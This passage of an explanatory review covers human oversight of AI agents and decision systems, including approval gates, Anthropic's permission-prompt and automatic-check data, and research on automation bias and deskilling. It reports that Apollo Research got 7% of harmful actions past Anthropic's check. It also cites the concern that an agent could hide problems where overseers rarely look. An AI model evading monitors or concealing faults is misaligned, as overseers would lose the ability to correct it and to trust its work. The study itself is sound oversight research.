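This keeps the rules consistent and the records in one place, but the gate still depends on the agent in two ways. First, the service receives only the steps that an agent submits. If the agent wrongly treats the database change as routine, it sends no request, so the company also needs to lock the database until an approval arrives. Second, the agent may supply the description that the person reads, because Cheng and Cheng let the service either fetch the facts from the company's own systems or accept them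 from the agent. Fetching them is safer, because an agent that has mistaken the live database for a test copy will repeat the mistake in its request.

Cheng and Cheng also suggest using the records to give agents more freedom, though they report no trial of the design. If people keep approving similar actions, the company might let the service approve them automatically, but this is reasonable only if people were reading the requests.

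### How often people approve, automate and interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that people supervised Claude Code differently as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work from the user's prompt until the agent stops.

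Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That may be right, but the higher interruption rate doesn't prove that experienced users pay closer attention. People who approve every action can redirect the agent by refusing one, so they have less need to interrupt. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

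The agent often starts the exchange itself. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while requests for approval made up 11%. These questions are useful, but they depend on the agent recognizing when it is unsure, so it will not ask when it is confident and wrong.

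Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

As with the planning system, whose users accepted 92% of its suggestions, a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Anthropic then gave the same commands to an automatic check, a program that blocks actions if they are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The published totals imply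 the following breakdown:

| | Automatic check blocked the command | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automatic check caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than the check alone. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

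In August, Anthropic made the automatic check the default on most of its plans. If the check blocks an action, the agent looks for another approach or asks the user. The manual prompts return after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

The experiment probably exaggerates how careless engineers are, since the testers worked in a practice environment where deleting a file would have done them no harm. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it doesn't report how many safe commands the check would have blocked. In a separate test, the safety company Apollo Research tried to get harmful actions past the check, which still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is probably too large for these problems to explain fully.

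Users were more willing to reject plans, perhaps because they read plans more carefully or because plans gave them more to disagree with, since an engineer can dislike a plan that is safe. Either way, people changed the agent's course far more often when it asked them what to do than when it asked whether it could run a command.

### An architect in the loop

A study of hardware design shows why correcting the specification can matter more than approving each step. In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification*, Mohammed (2025) used an agent to design two simple processors. The agent worked from a blueprint, a file that lists the processor's components, how they connect and the settings they share. The engineer could write the blueprint or have the agent draft it from a description.

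For each component, the agent wrote code describing the circuit and a test for it. One program checked the code's structure for errors, and another ran the test. After a failure, the agent analyzed the error and proposed a fix, which the engineer accepted or rejected. The engineer could also edit the code directly, or take over once the agent reached its limit on attempts (three, for example). The agent then joined the components and compared the whole processor, instruction by instruction, with a software model of how it should behave.

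The agent was good at single components but bad at keeping them consistent. For example, different components used different codes for the same instruction. If one component uses code 5 for "add" and another uses it for "subtract", each can pass its own test, but the processor will still give wrong answers. An engineer who approves changes one component at a time could easily approve both. Mohammed solved the problem by putting a single table of instruction codes in the blueprint and having the agent regenerate the components from it.

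Other faults appeared only after the engineer fixed earlier ones. At first, the processor had no file of instructions to run. Once it had one, it became clear that components were passing each other numbers of different lengths. Mohammed concludes that the engineer should resolve gaps and contradictions in the specification before the agent starts, then guide the debugging and decide on fixes.

The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on one person's account of two small designs. One ran on a physical chip, and the other reached only synthesis, the step that turns the code into a circuit layout. Mohammed says the agent automated more than 80% of the repetitive coding and first tests, but he doesn't explain how he arrived at the figure or report how many proposed fixes he rejected. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may keep components consistent more reliably.

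### Tired overseers and better-chosen interruptions

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the design of today's agents makes good oversight harder and, over time, makes people worse at it. Users have to get their work done and also check that it is safe, and frequent prompts to check safety interrupt the work. Agents also produce plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can follow them. People respond by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. The longer they rely on an agent, the less they practice the skills they need to judge its work.

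Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could make this worse, though they don't show that it has happened. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and use it in training. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favor that kind of output, even if nobody intends it, and careful checking will become even less likely. Raters who prefer long answers teach a chatbot to pad in the same way. Cheng and Cheng's idea of automating whatever people repeatedly approve would have a similar weakness.

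Their proposed remedies fall into six groups:

| Kind of remedy | What it might mean for the shop's engineer |
|---|---|
| Friction at important moments | Writing down a view of the database change before seeing the agent's recommendation |
| Choosing what needs approval | Reviewing related changes together, after software has checked whatever needs no judgment |
| Monitoring the oversight | Finding planted errors in the agent's work, so that the company can see how many get through |
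| Training and practice | Regularly writing some code without the agent |
| Workload | Taking breaks and rotating between tasks |
| Roles and incentives | Leaving approval to a colleague who gains nothing from a quick release |

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a manager could use the results to judge employees' performance. They also cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

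Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent requires a person to decide whether it may act, often in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first argument is stronger, since faster change could also bring better automatic checks.

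Anthropic's case for fewer prompts overlaps with the position of Mitchell and colleagues. Anthropic's experiment was a planted-error test of the kind they recommend, and the fall from 17% to 5% supports their claim that repeated approvals wear down attention. Mitchell and colleagues also want people to approve fewer things, thinking harder about each and leaving the rest to software.

They disagree more about what happens to people the agent rarely consults. Anthropic expects experienced users to watch and intervene when it matters. Mitchell and colleagues expect people who aren't taking part to lose track of the work, which is also why Richard Smith wanted pilots to keep flying alongside the automatic system. The February data can't settle this, because an interruption rate doesn't measure how many problems people missed.

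For routine commands, the evidence favors an automatic check over a person clicking through prompts. But a check for dangerous commands can't detect whether the agent is building what the engineer wanted. If the engineer asked for refunds to the customer's original card and the new code refunds to a gift card, every command the agent ran may still have been harmless. The engineer's attention is more useful at the plan, the half-shipped order and the final acceptance, and some of Mitchell and colleagues' friction would be worthwhile there. They don't report testing their remedies in combination, so it isn't known how much attention these would save. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

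### Mathematicians who check and explain AI-generated proofs

A person can check a mathematical result by reading its proof, without following how the agent found it. In *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a problem that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network with the smallest total length, such as the cable routes that join ten towns using the least cable. "Linear time" means that a network twice as large takes about twice as long to solve, and "deterministic" means that the method makes no random choices.

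The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three researchers, who credit the main ideas to OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and say their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify.

Researchers divided the work differently in two other papers on spanning trees from the same month. For *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), the researchers developed the ideas for two theorems in discussion with an OpenAI model, then checked that everything, including the references, was correct and original. The disclosure in *Randomized MST Certification beyond Cacti* (2026) lists checking and reviewing the results among the tasks that the researchers gave to AI models. All three papers could be labelled "AI-assisted", but readers could not tell from that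 label who had checked the proof.

Some results are becoming impractical to check by hand. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (The Economist, 2026) reports that many AI-powered proofs are too big for people to digest. Small errors also get through. OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October and withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported.

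A proof checker such as Lean can take over the line-by-line checking of a proof. A person or an AI system writes the definitions, theorem and proof in Lean's formal language, and Lean checks that each step follows from its rules. A sign error that breaks the argument makes the check fail. The length of a proof affects the reliability of this check much less than it affects a human reader's.

Lean doesn't check whether a theorem is the one people meant to prove. For example, someone who wants to prove that a program finds minimum spanning trees might state formally that it returns a set of links with no cycles and a total weight no greater than that of any spanning tree. If no link has a negative weight, a program that returns no links meets both conditions, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The statement doesn't require the links to connect every point, and a person has to notice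 the omission.

Even the corrected statement would leave out speed. To confirm a linear-time result, the formal version also has to define what counts as one step and bound the number of steps. The person now has much less to check, since the statement and its definitions may fill one page while the proof fills hundreds, but a mistake on that page can make the proof irrelevant.

Brown University's *Return to Moravia* (2026), a programming assignment, gives students practice at directing an AI model. They have Anthropic's model Claude translate a program they have already written for finding minimum spanning trees into Lean, and then work on a proof. The instructions tell them to keep the Lean version close to their own code so they can recognize it. They also have Claude avoid Mathlib, Lean's large library of mathematics, because it would make the result harder for them to understand. Lean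 normally requires evidence that a function will always finish. Students can exempt a function from this requirement to get it running, but they have to remove the exemption later because it makes the function useless for proofs.

Mathematicians also explain what a correct proof contributes. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, discusses one of OpenAI's October results. It concerns the number of colors needed to color a flat plane so that any two points exactly one unit apart have different colors. Earlier work had shown that four colors weren't enough, using a network of 1,581 points that another researcher later cut to 509. OpenAI proved that five aren't enough either, and the proof has a Lean version.

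The proof shows that any successful coloring with five colors would imply another coloring with certain regular properties, then shows that no coloring with those properties can exist. Gasarch had assumed instead that the AI found a larger network. Others had studied regular colorings, but using them to reach a conclusion about all colorings was new. Lean can confirm the proof without this background, but a mathematician needs it to see where else the method might work.

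### The STOC video rule

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now tests whether authors understand their papers. Its *Explaining the New Policies* argues that AI has made it much easier to solve important problems without understanding them, and that a talk is of little use if the speaker can't answer basic questions. For the 2027 conference, each author can appear on at most five submissions, and all submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose how. The *Call for Papers* says that every listed author must be human and is responsible for the submission.

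Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author, visible on screen, explains the result and the ideas behind the proof. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. The organizers treat a paper without a video as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk, regardless of the paper's technical merits.

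The rule gives authors a reason to learn what their paper says, which a signature doesn't. The test is limited because an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI system wrote, and viewers can't ask questions of a recorded speaker. A clear talk also doesn't show that a proof is correct, so reviewers have to judge the paper separately. They don't have to watch the videos, and few could watch many of them. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. At 20 to 30 minutes each, the talks would run for about 555 to 830 hours.

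## How often reviewers catch an AI system's errors

A reviewer can make an AI system's output worse as well as better, because reviewers sometimes reject correct answers. Whether review helps overall depends on how often the reviewer corrects wrong answers, how often they reject right ones, and the system's own accuracy.

### When review improves accuracy

Suppose an AI system is right with probability *a*. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *d* of its correct outputs. After review, the accuracy is

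$$a + (1-a)c - ad$$

Review helps only if the reviewer fixes more errors than they add, which means that

$$\frac{c}{d} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

A system that is 90% accurate gives nine correct outputs for every wrong one, so review improves accuracy only if the reviewer is more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong output as to spoil a correct one. If the reviewer spoils 5% of the correct outputs and corrects 60% of the errors, accuracy rises to 91.5%. If the reviewer still spoils 5% but corrects only 30% of the errors, accuracy falls to 88.5%.

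| Accuracy of the AI system | Ratio *c*/*d* must exceed | Most correct outputs that a reviewer who fixes 60% of errors can spoil before review does harm |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 2.7 | 22% |
| 90% | 9 | 6.7% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.6% |

When an AI system is 99% accurate, a reviewer who fixes 60% of its errors and spoils 5% of its correct outputs lowers accuracy to just under 95%. Out of 1,000 outputs, the reviewer corrects 6 of the 10 errors but spoils about 50 of the 990 correct outputs, so about eight in nine of their overrides are mistakes.

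The formula assumes that each case has one right answer, that the reviewer looks at every output, and that an error counts as corrected only if the reviewer supplies the right answer. It also treats *c* and *d* as fixed, although people may check less carefully as a system improves, and it counts all mistakes equally. If leaving an error in place does 20 times as much harm as making a correct output wrong, the ratio needed at 99% accuracy drops from 99 to about 5. A reviewer who lowers the accuracy of cancer screening might therefore still reduce overall harm.

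### What the experiments find on average

Many experiments compare people working with an AI system only against people working alone. Others also test the system alone, which shows whether the person adds anything. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments of this second kind, all published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

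People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. This is a low bar when the system is the more accurate of the two, because a person can then improve just by accepting everything it produces, as *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out. Compared with whichever did better alone, the person or the system, the combination did worse:

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two (*g*) |
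|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks, with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks, with open-ended content | +0.19 |
| AI system better than the person | −0.54 |
| Person better than the AI system | +0.46 |

The gain on creation tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, though the difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in writing or drawing, a person can supply the idea while the system fills in routine detail. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the system each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the answers. Only three of the experiments gave the person and the system separate parts of the job.

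The review describes two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues that show how much depends on the person. The AI system was 73% accurate on both, so the reviewer needed the same ratio of 2.7. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the system, which was worse than the system alone. In identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the system. By the formula, they must have corrected at least 63% of the system's errors on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the system.

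Most of those experiments predate current generative tools. In a follow-up, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find experiments on generative AI and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (by 0.35). The 0.35 figure comes from only 54 experiments and falls to 0.20 when eight unusual ones are left out. Combinations did better where people and AI divided the labor, but the experiments differed in other ways too, so the division may not be the cause.

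*The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2025), a review of 15 studies with 498 physicians, finds that physicians with LLM assistance did slightly better than unaided physicians (0.20). Another review, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reports that clinicians with a language model did not always do better than the model alone.

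Organizations often don't know in advance which option is better, and a system that was better last year may have developed a fault since. These averages therefore don't mean that organizations should simply use the better option.

### Physicians and a failing system

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether physicians would notice such a fault. They asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI system's help. They call all 48 physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The participants learned at the start that the system had been 96% accurate in earlier tests.

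In fact the researchers had set the recommendations themselves. The sounds came in four blocks of ten, and the recommendations were right for nine sounds in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block, the on-screen picture of each sound also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was broken.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. In the first block, the system was 90% accurate, so participants must have wrongly rejected at least 9.5% of its correct answers. In the last block, the system was always wrong, so participants corrected 58.3% of its errors. Someone who ignored the system and tossed a coin would have corrected about half.

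Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed. After ten wrong answers in a row, average trust in the system had fallen only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

Half of the participants classified each sound before seeing the system's recommendation and could then change their answer. Schlicker and colleagues expected this group to catch more errors. In the last block it scored 52.1%, against 64.6% for those who saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group, this gap could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first is harmful, but it gives no sign that it helps. The group that judged first also became less confident in its initial answers as the system got worse, though those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker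 and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the system.

The accuracy of real systems rarely falls from 90% to zero within an hour, and physicians in practice can examine the patient. But physicians are also busier than volunteers in a quiet room, and a fault that affects one case in twenty is harder to notice than one that affects every case.

### Automation bias

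Automation bias can lead a reviewer to follow an AI system's wrong advice or to miss something because the system didn't flag it. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* calls these errors of commission and omission.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that measured how often radiologists follow wrong advice. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

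| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The gap somewhat overstates the harm from bad advice, because correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the middle column.

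The bias may not be specific to machines. In the *Do as AI say* experiments, physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, whether it was labeled as coming from an AI system or from another person.

People also reject good advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists working alone misdiagnosed 20.6% of severe cases of a narrowed heart valve. An AI system rated severe narrowing as highly probable in every severe case, but seeing its results reduced the cardiologists' misdiagnoses only slightly. Telling reviewers to be more skeptical is therefore risky, because it may raise *d* along with *c*.

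Researchers have tested several remedies:

- **Judging first.** The evidence conflicts. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, clinicians deferred more to an AI system when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, and Green and Chen's lay participants predicted slightly better when they made their own estimate first. The heart-sound experiment found no benefit.
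- **Explanations and confidence levels.** Neither made a significant difference in the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues. Their 2026 analysis links explanations to larger gains over people working alone.
- **Feedback on outcomes.** People who learn which answers were right can work out when to trust the system. The evidence is promising but indirect.
- **Hiding doubtful outputs.** Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, report that a second model can improve joint performance by holding back poor predictions, so that the reviewer never has to resist them.

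Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) make the case for feedback in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, which reanalyzes the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. A typical study gave people about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no information about which answers had been right. Only ten of the papers included feedback. When people had explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together fell 0.31 short of whichever did better alone, but when people had both, the combination exceeded it by 0.30.

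That could explain why explanations alone help so little. An explanation can sound convincing whether or not the answer is right, and feedback lets people learn which ones to believe. But the favorable figure comes from 24 results, its uncertainty range includes zero, and none of those studies varied only the feedback. Green and Chen did vary feedback, and their participants' predictions got worse.

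Feedback is also slow in some of the jobs where it would be most useful. A radiologist may wait two years to learn that a woman whose scan looked clear had cancer.

### Rare errors and vigilance

Reviewers can miss errors even when they don't trust the system too much, because it is hard to keep looking for something that almost never appears. Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which was about industrial plants and aircraft, cited research showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a source of information for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Bainbridge concluded that people could not do the monitoring that designers had left to them. An automatic alarm could do it instead, but someone would then have to notice if the alarm failed.

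This problem gets worse as the system improves. A lawyer who checks 50 citations a day from a tool that is 99% accurate will find one error every two days on average. Most of the lawyer's suspicions will turn out to be unfounded, and the lawyer would naturally become less suspicious. Something similar may have happened to Anthropic's testers, who refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

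One remedy is to give reviewers an extra warning sign. The mismatched pictures in the heart-sound experiment were one such sign, but participants still didn't reliably override the system. The pictures changed in the same block in which the system's accuracy fell to zero, so the experiment can't show whether the sign helped.

Another approach is to direct reviewers' attention to the cases most likely to need it, as MASAI did by sending the riskiest scans to two radiologists. Problems are then more common among the cases that get a second look, but this doesn't help reviewers catch an error when the system wrongly rates a case as low-risk.

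Schlicker and colleagues also want hospitals and developers to watch for faults across many patients, for example by tracking changes in how often a system reports a condition. Their experiment shows a limit of such tracking. In the experiment's four blocks, the system called six, seven, six and five of the ten sounds abnormal. The true number was always five, so the count was right only in the block where every answer was wrong. To catch that fault, a hospital would need to compare the system's answers with later diagnoses.

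Planted errors can measure how alert reviewers are, as they did in Anthropic's test. The test didn't measure whether people stay more alert when they know planted errors are coming, which an employer would need to know before relying on the method.

### Loss of practice

Bainbridge's best-known irony is that operators get little practice at the work an automatic system does for them, but usually take over because something has gone wrong, when the job is harder than normal. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most investment in operator training. Bainbridge proposed that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, if that isn't possible, practice on a simulator.

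The most-discussed evidence involving AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced an AI detection system in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

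The clinics switched the AI system on or off depending on the date, so the doctors who did worse without it were still using it on other days. Some accounts incorrectly describe this as what happened when AI was taken away.

The study was observational, and a lot else changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its national screening program in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The two groups of patients also differed in sex and in how many had sedation. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remain. Zhou also notes that the study didn't record how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

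Some detailed results also fit poorly with a general loss of skill. With the AI system switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the 28.4% they found before it was introduced. The difference could be chance, but a change in patients or workload would lower detection both with and without AI, whereas lost practice should mainly lower it without AI. Most of the fall came from the five female doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's rate fell by a statistically insignificant 2.9 points. The number of advanced adenomas per patient hardly changed.

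A Norwegian trial did remove the AI system. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
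|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but most of it disappears after adjusting for which doctors did the procedures. The trial also cannot rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the uncertainty range extends down to a rate of roughly 23%, which would be a fall almost as large as the Polish one.

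Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right if doctors rely on the system while they have it and recover once it is gone. In that case the Polish doctors would have changed their habits without losing their ability. A hospital whose system failed for one afternoon would still have a problem, because its doctors would have no time to readjust.

Neither study tested Bainbridge's remedy by comparing doctors who practiced without AI with doctors who didn't. Doctors at the Polish clinics happened to work without the system regularly, so if AI did cause the fall there, this wasn't enough to prevent it.

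### Lack of independent information

An alert, skilled and suitably skeptical reviewer can still miss an error because they have no way to see it. Suppose an AI system diagnoses 90% of cases correctly and a physician alone diagnoses 85%. If their mistakes are unrelated, at least one of them is right in 98.5% of cases. If the physician also misdiagnoses every case the system misdiagnoses, at least one is right in only 90% of cases, and the physician can't correct any of the system's errors. The physician is equally accurate in both situations, so a hospital can't learn how useful their review will be by testing them without the system.

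A reviewer and an AI system are likely to make the same mistakes when they work from the same evidence. The participants in the heart-sound experiment had little besides the recording, whereas a physician at a bedside could also take the patient's pulse or ask about breathlessness.

The remedy with the best results is to have people and AI systems judge separately, then combine their answers by a rule. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that used more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because people and models made different mistakes. Berger and colleagues likewise consider the benefit of statistically combining independent judgments well documented, in contrast to the poor results when people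 see an AI system's answer and decide what to do with it.

Combining answers this way takes the final decision away from the physician. A hospital could instead record the physician's first answer and send cases where the physician and the system disagree to a second physician. In the heart-sound experiment, the accuracy of participants' first answers remained steady as the system failed, but participants lost accuracy when they saw its recommendation and changed their answers.

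## Whether the original role's benefits carry over to the adapted roles

A person's judgment adds most when they know or notice something that the AI system misses. Their job determines whether they get the chance, and people whom others describe as "in the loop" do at least eight different jobs:

| Role | What the person judges | What changes as a result | Can they stop an output? | Who usually answers for harm | What counts as success |
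|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | One example, such as a photograph | The model, after training | No | The developer or the organization using the model | Accurate predictions on new cases |
| Rater | Sample answers | The model, after training | No | The developer or the organization using the model | People prefer the new model's answers |
| Approver | One proposed decision or action | Whether it takes effect | Yes | The organization, sometimes the approver | Bad proposals refused, good ones not held up |
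| Supervisor | A running system's behavior | The outcome, if they step in | Yes, if there is time | The organization, though blame often falls on the supervisor | Harm prevented with few needless interruptions |
| Designer as evaluator | A proposed design | The next proposal | Yes, by not choosing it | The designer and the company | A design that works for its users |
| Designer as editor | A generated screen or image | That file, and sometimes the tool's instructions | Yes, before release | The designer and the company | A product that needs no further repair |
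| Professional reviewer | A finished draft or finding | The document or decision | Yes | The professional, often with their employer | Errors caught, including omissions |
| Director of agents | Plans, requests and finished work | The agent's next step | Only if they see it before it takes effect | The user or their employer | The intended result, with no damage on the way |

Annotators and raters can't stop an output, but training can average out their mistakes, an advantage over the other roles. Suppose each rater picks the better answer 84% of the time. If three raters judge the same pair independently, the majority's choice is right about 93% of the time. An equally accurate approver gets 16 of every 100 decisions wrong, and each mistake may affect somebody. An organization could assign three approvers to every case, but it would have to pay them for as long as the system runs.

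### The argument from training to deployment

US policymakers often treat a human in the loop as the default safeguard for AI in government. According to Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, they reason that accountability stays intact if the system assists and a person reviews its output. A similar argument about safety borrows its support from machine learning:

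1. Human judgment improves models during training.
2. The people who supply that judgment are humans in the loop.
3. A professional who reviews a deployed system's outputs is also a human in the loop.
4. Therefore, professional review makes the deployed system safer.

The premises are broadly true in ordinary usage. Raters' comparisons did improve OpenAI's models, and people do call both raters and reviewers "humans in the loop". The conclusion doesn't follow, because the phrase means someone whose judgment changes the model when it refers to a rater, but someone whose judgment changes one outcome when it refers to a reviewer.

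Marking essays can make pupils better writers if they get the comments back. A university admissions officer also marks essays, but this doesn't improve the applicants' writing. It may keep out weak applicants, which is a separate benefit and needs its own evidence. For AI systems, "improvement" is also ambiguous, since raters may prefer an answer that isn't safe to act on.

A sound argument has to start from the reviewer's actual circumstances. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets four conditions for effective oversight: causal power over the outcome, epistemic access (adequate understanding of the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Imagine a benefits office where an AI system flags claimants who may have undeclared income, and a caseworker decides whether to stop their payments. To conclude that the caseworker's review reduces harm, the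 office would need these premises:

- The caseworker can tell wrong flags from right ones well enough that the errors they fix outweigh any they add.
- They can see evidence that the system lacked or may have misread, such as payslips.
- They have time to look at it.
- They can clear a claimant without asking a manager or missing a target.
- They want to get the decision right and are alert enough to try.

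Success in training doesn't establish any of these, and they can stop being true, for example if the office doubles its caseload. Melanie Fink's analysis of Article 14, summarized by Universiteit Leiden (2026), makes similar points under the headings of authority, comprehension and environment. Fink warns against assuming that a human in the loop automatically makes decisions safer or fairer.

A caseworker needs less ability to stop a decision than to correct it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller et al., 2025) observes that common designs expect people to correct an output, which requires them to be as capable as the machine at the original task. To halt the process, a person only has to recognize that something is wrong. A caseworker who couldn't calculate the right payment might still notice that the income belongs to someone else with the same name, and put the case on hold.

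### Humanwashing

Wilson and colleagues argue that the vagueness of "human in the loop" is useful to people who promote AI systems. They use the term "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for language that shows a system in the best possible light and leaves out uncomfortable facts. They think European law has encouraged it. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those that are "solely" automated, and a proposed directive on AI liability, which the EU has since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. Under such rules, a company can benefit from mentioning a person without explaining what the person does, although the SCHUFA ruling has made this harder under the GDPR.

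They also object to the loop metaphor itself, because a decision system's output doesn't return to its inputs as it would in a control loop. The benefits office might use tax records, bank data and application forms, but its decision doesn't normally go back to any of those sources.

Some tools do learn from their users' input. GUIDE uses a designer's edits to change the screens it produces next, and Rahwan gives the everyday example of software that learns to predict its user's next word. Wilson and colleagues accept that such learning is a real loop, but add that decision systems built this way are nowhere near deployment in consequential settings, and that nobody designed learning loops to provide oversight.

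Since 2012, lawyers have trained document classifiers during lawsuits with a court's approval, and what the software finds can decide a case, so the claim about deployment is too strong. The point about oversight is more convincing, because GUIDE would learn a designer's preference for illegible pale text as readily as a preference for clear text.

A loop in which the system learns from people doesn't guarantee safety, and it can even make oversight harder. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that an agent able to predict what its overseer is unlikely to inspect could keep problems where nobody will look. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want developers to check users' approvals against an independent measure of how well those users were reviewing before treating preference-based training as part of oversight. A person can also be useful without such a loop. A caseworker who clears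 a wrongly flagged claimant has protected that claimant even if the system never learns from the correction.

Baum and Laux would keep the term "human in the loop" and give it their exact causal definition. That offers little protection against humanwashing, because a caseworker who approves every flag without reading it still meets the definition, and a vendor could truthfully say that the system has a human in the loop. Baum and Laux accept that meeting the definition doesn't guarantee effective oversight.

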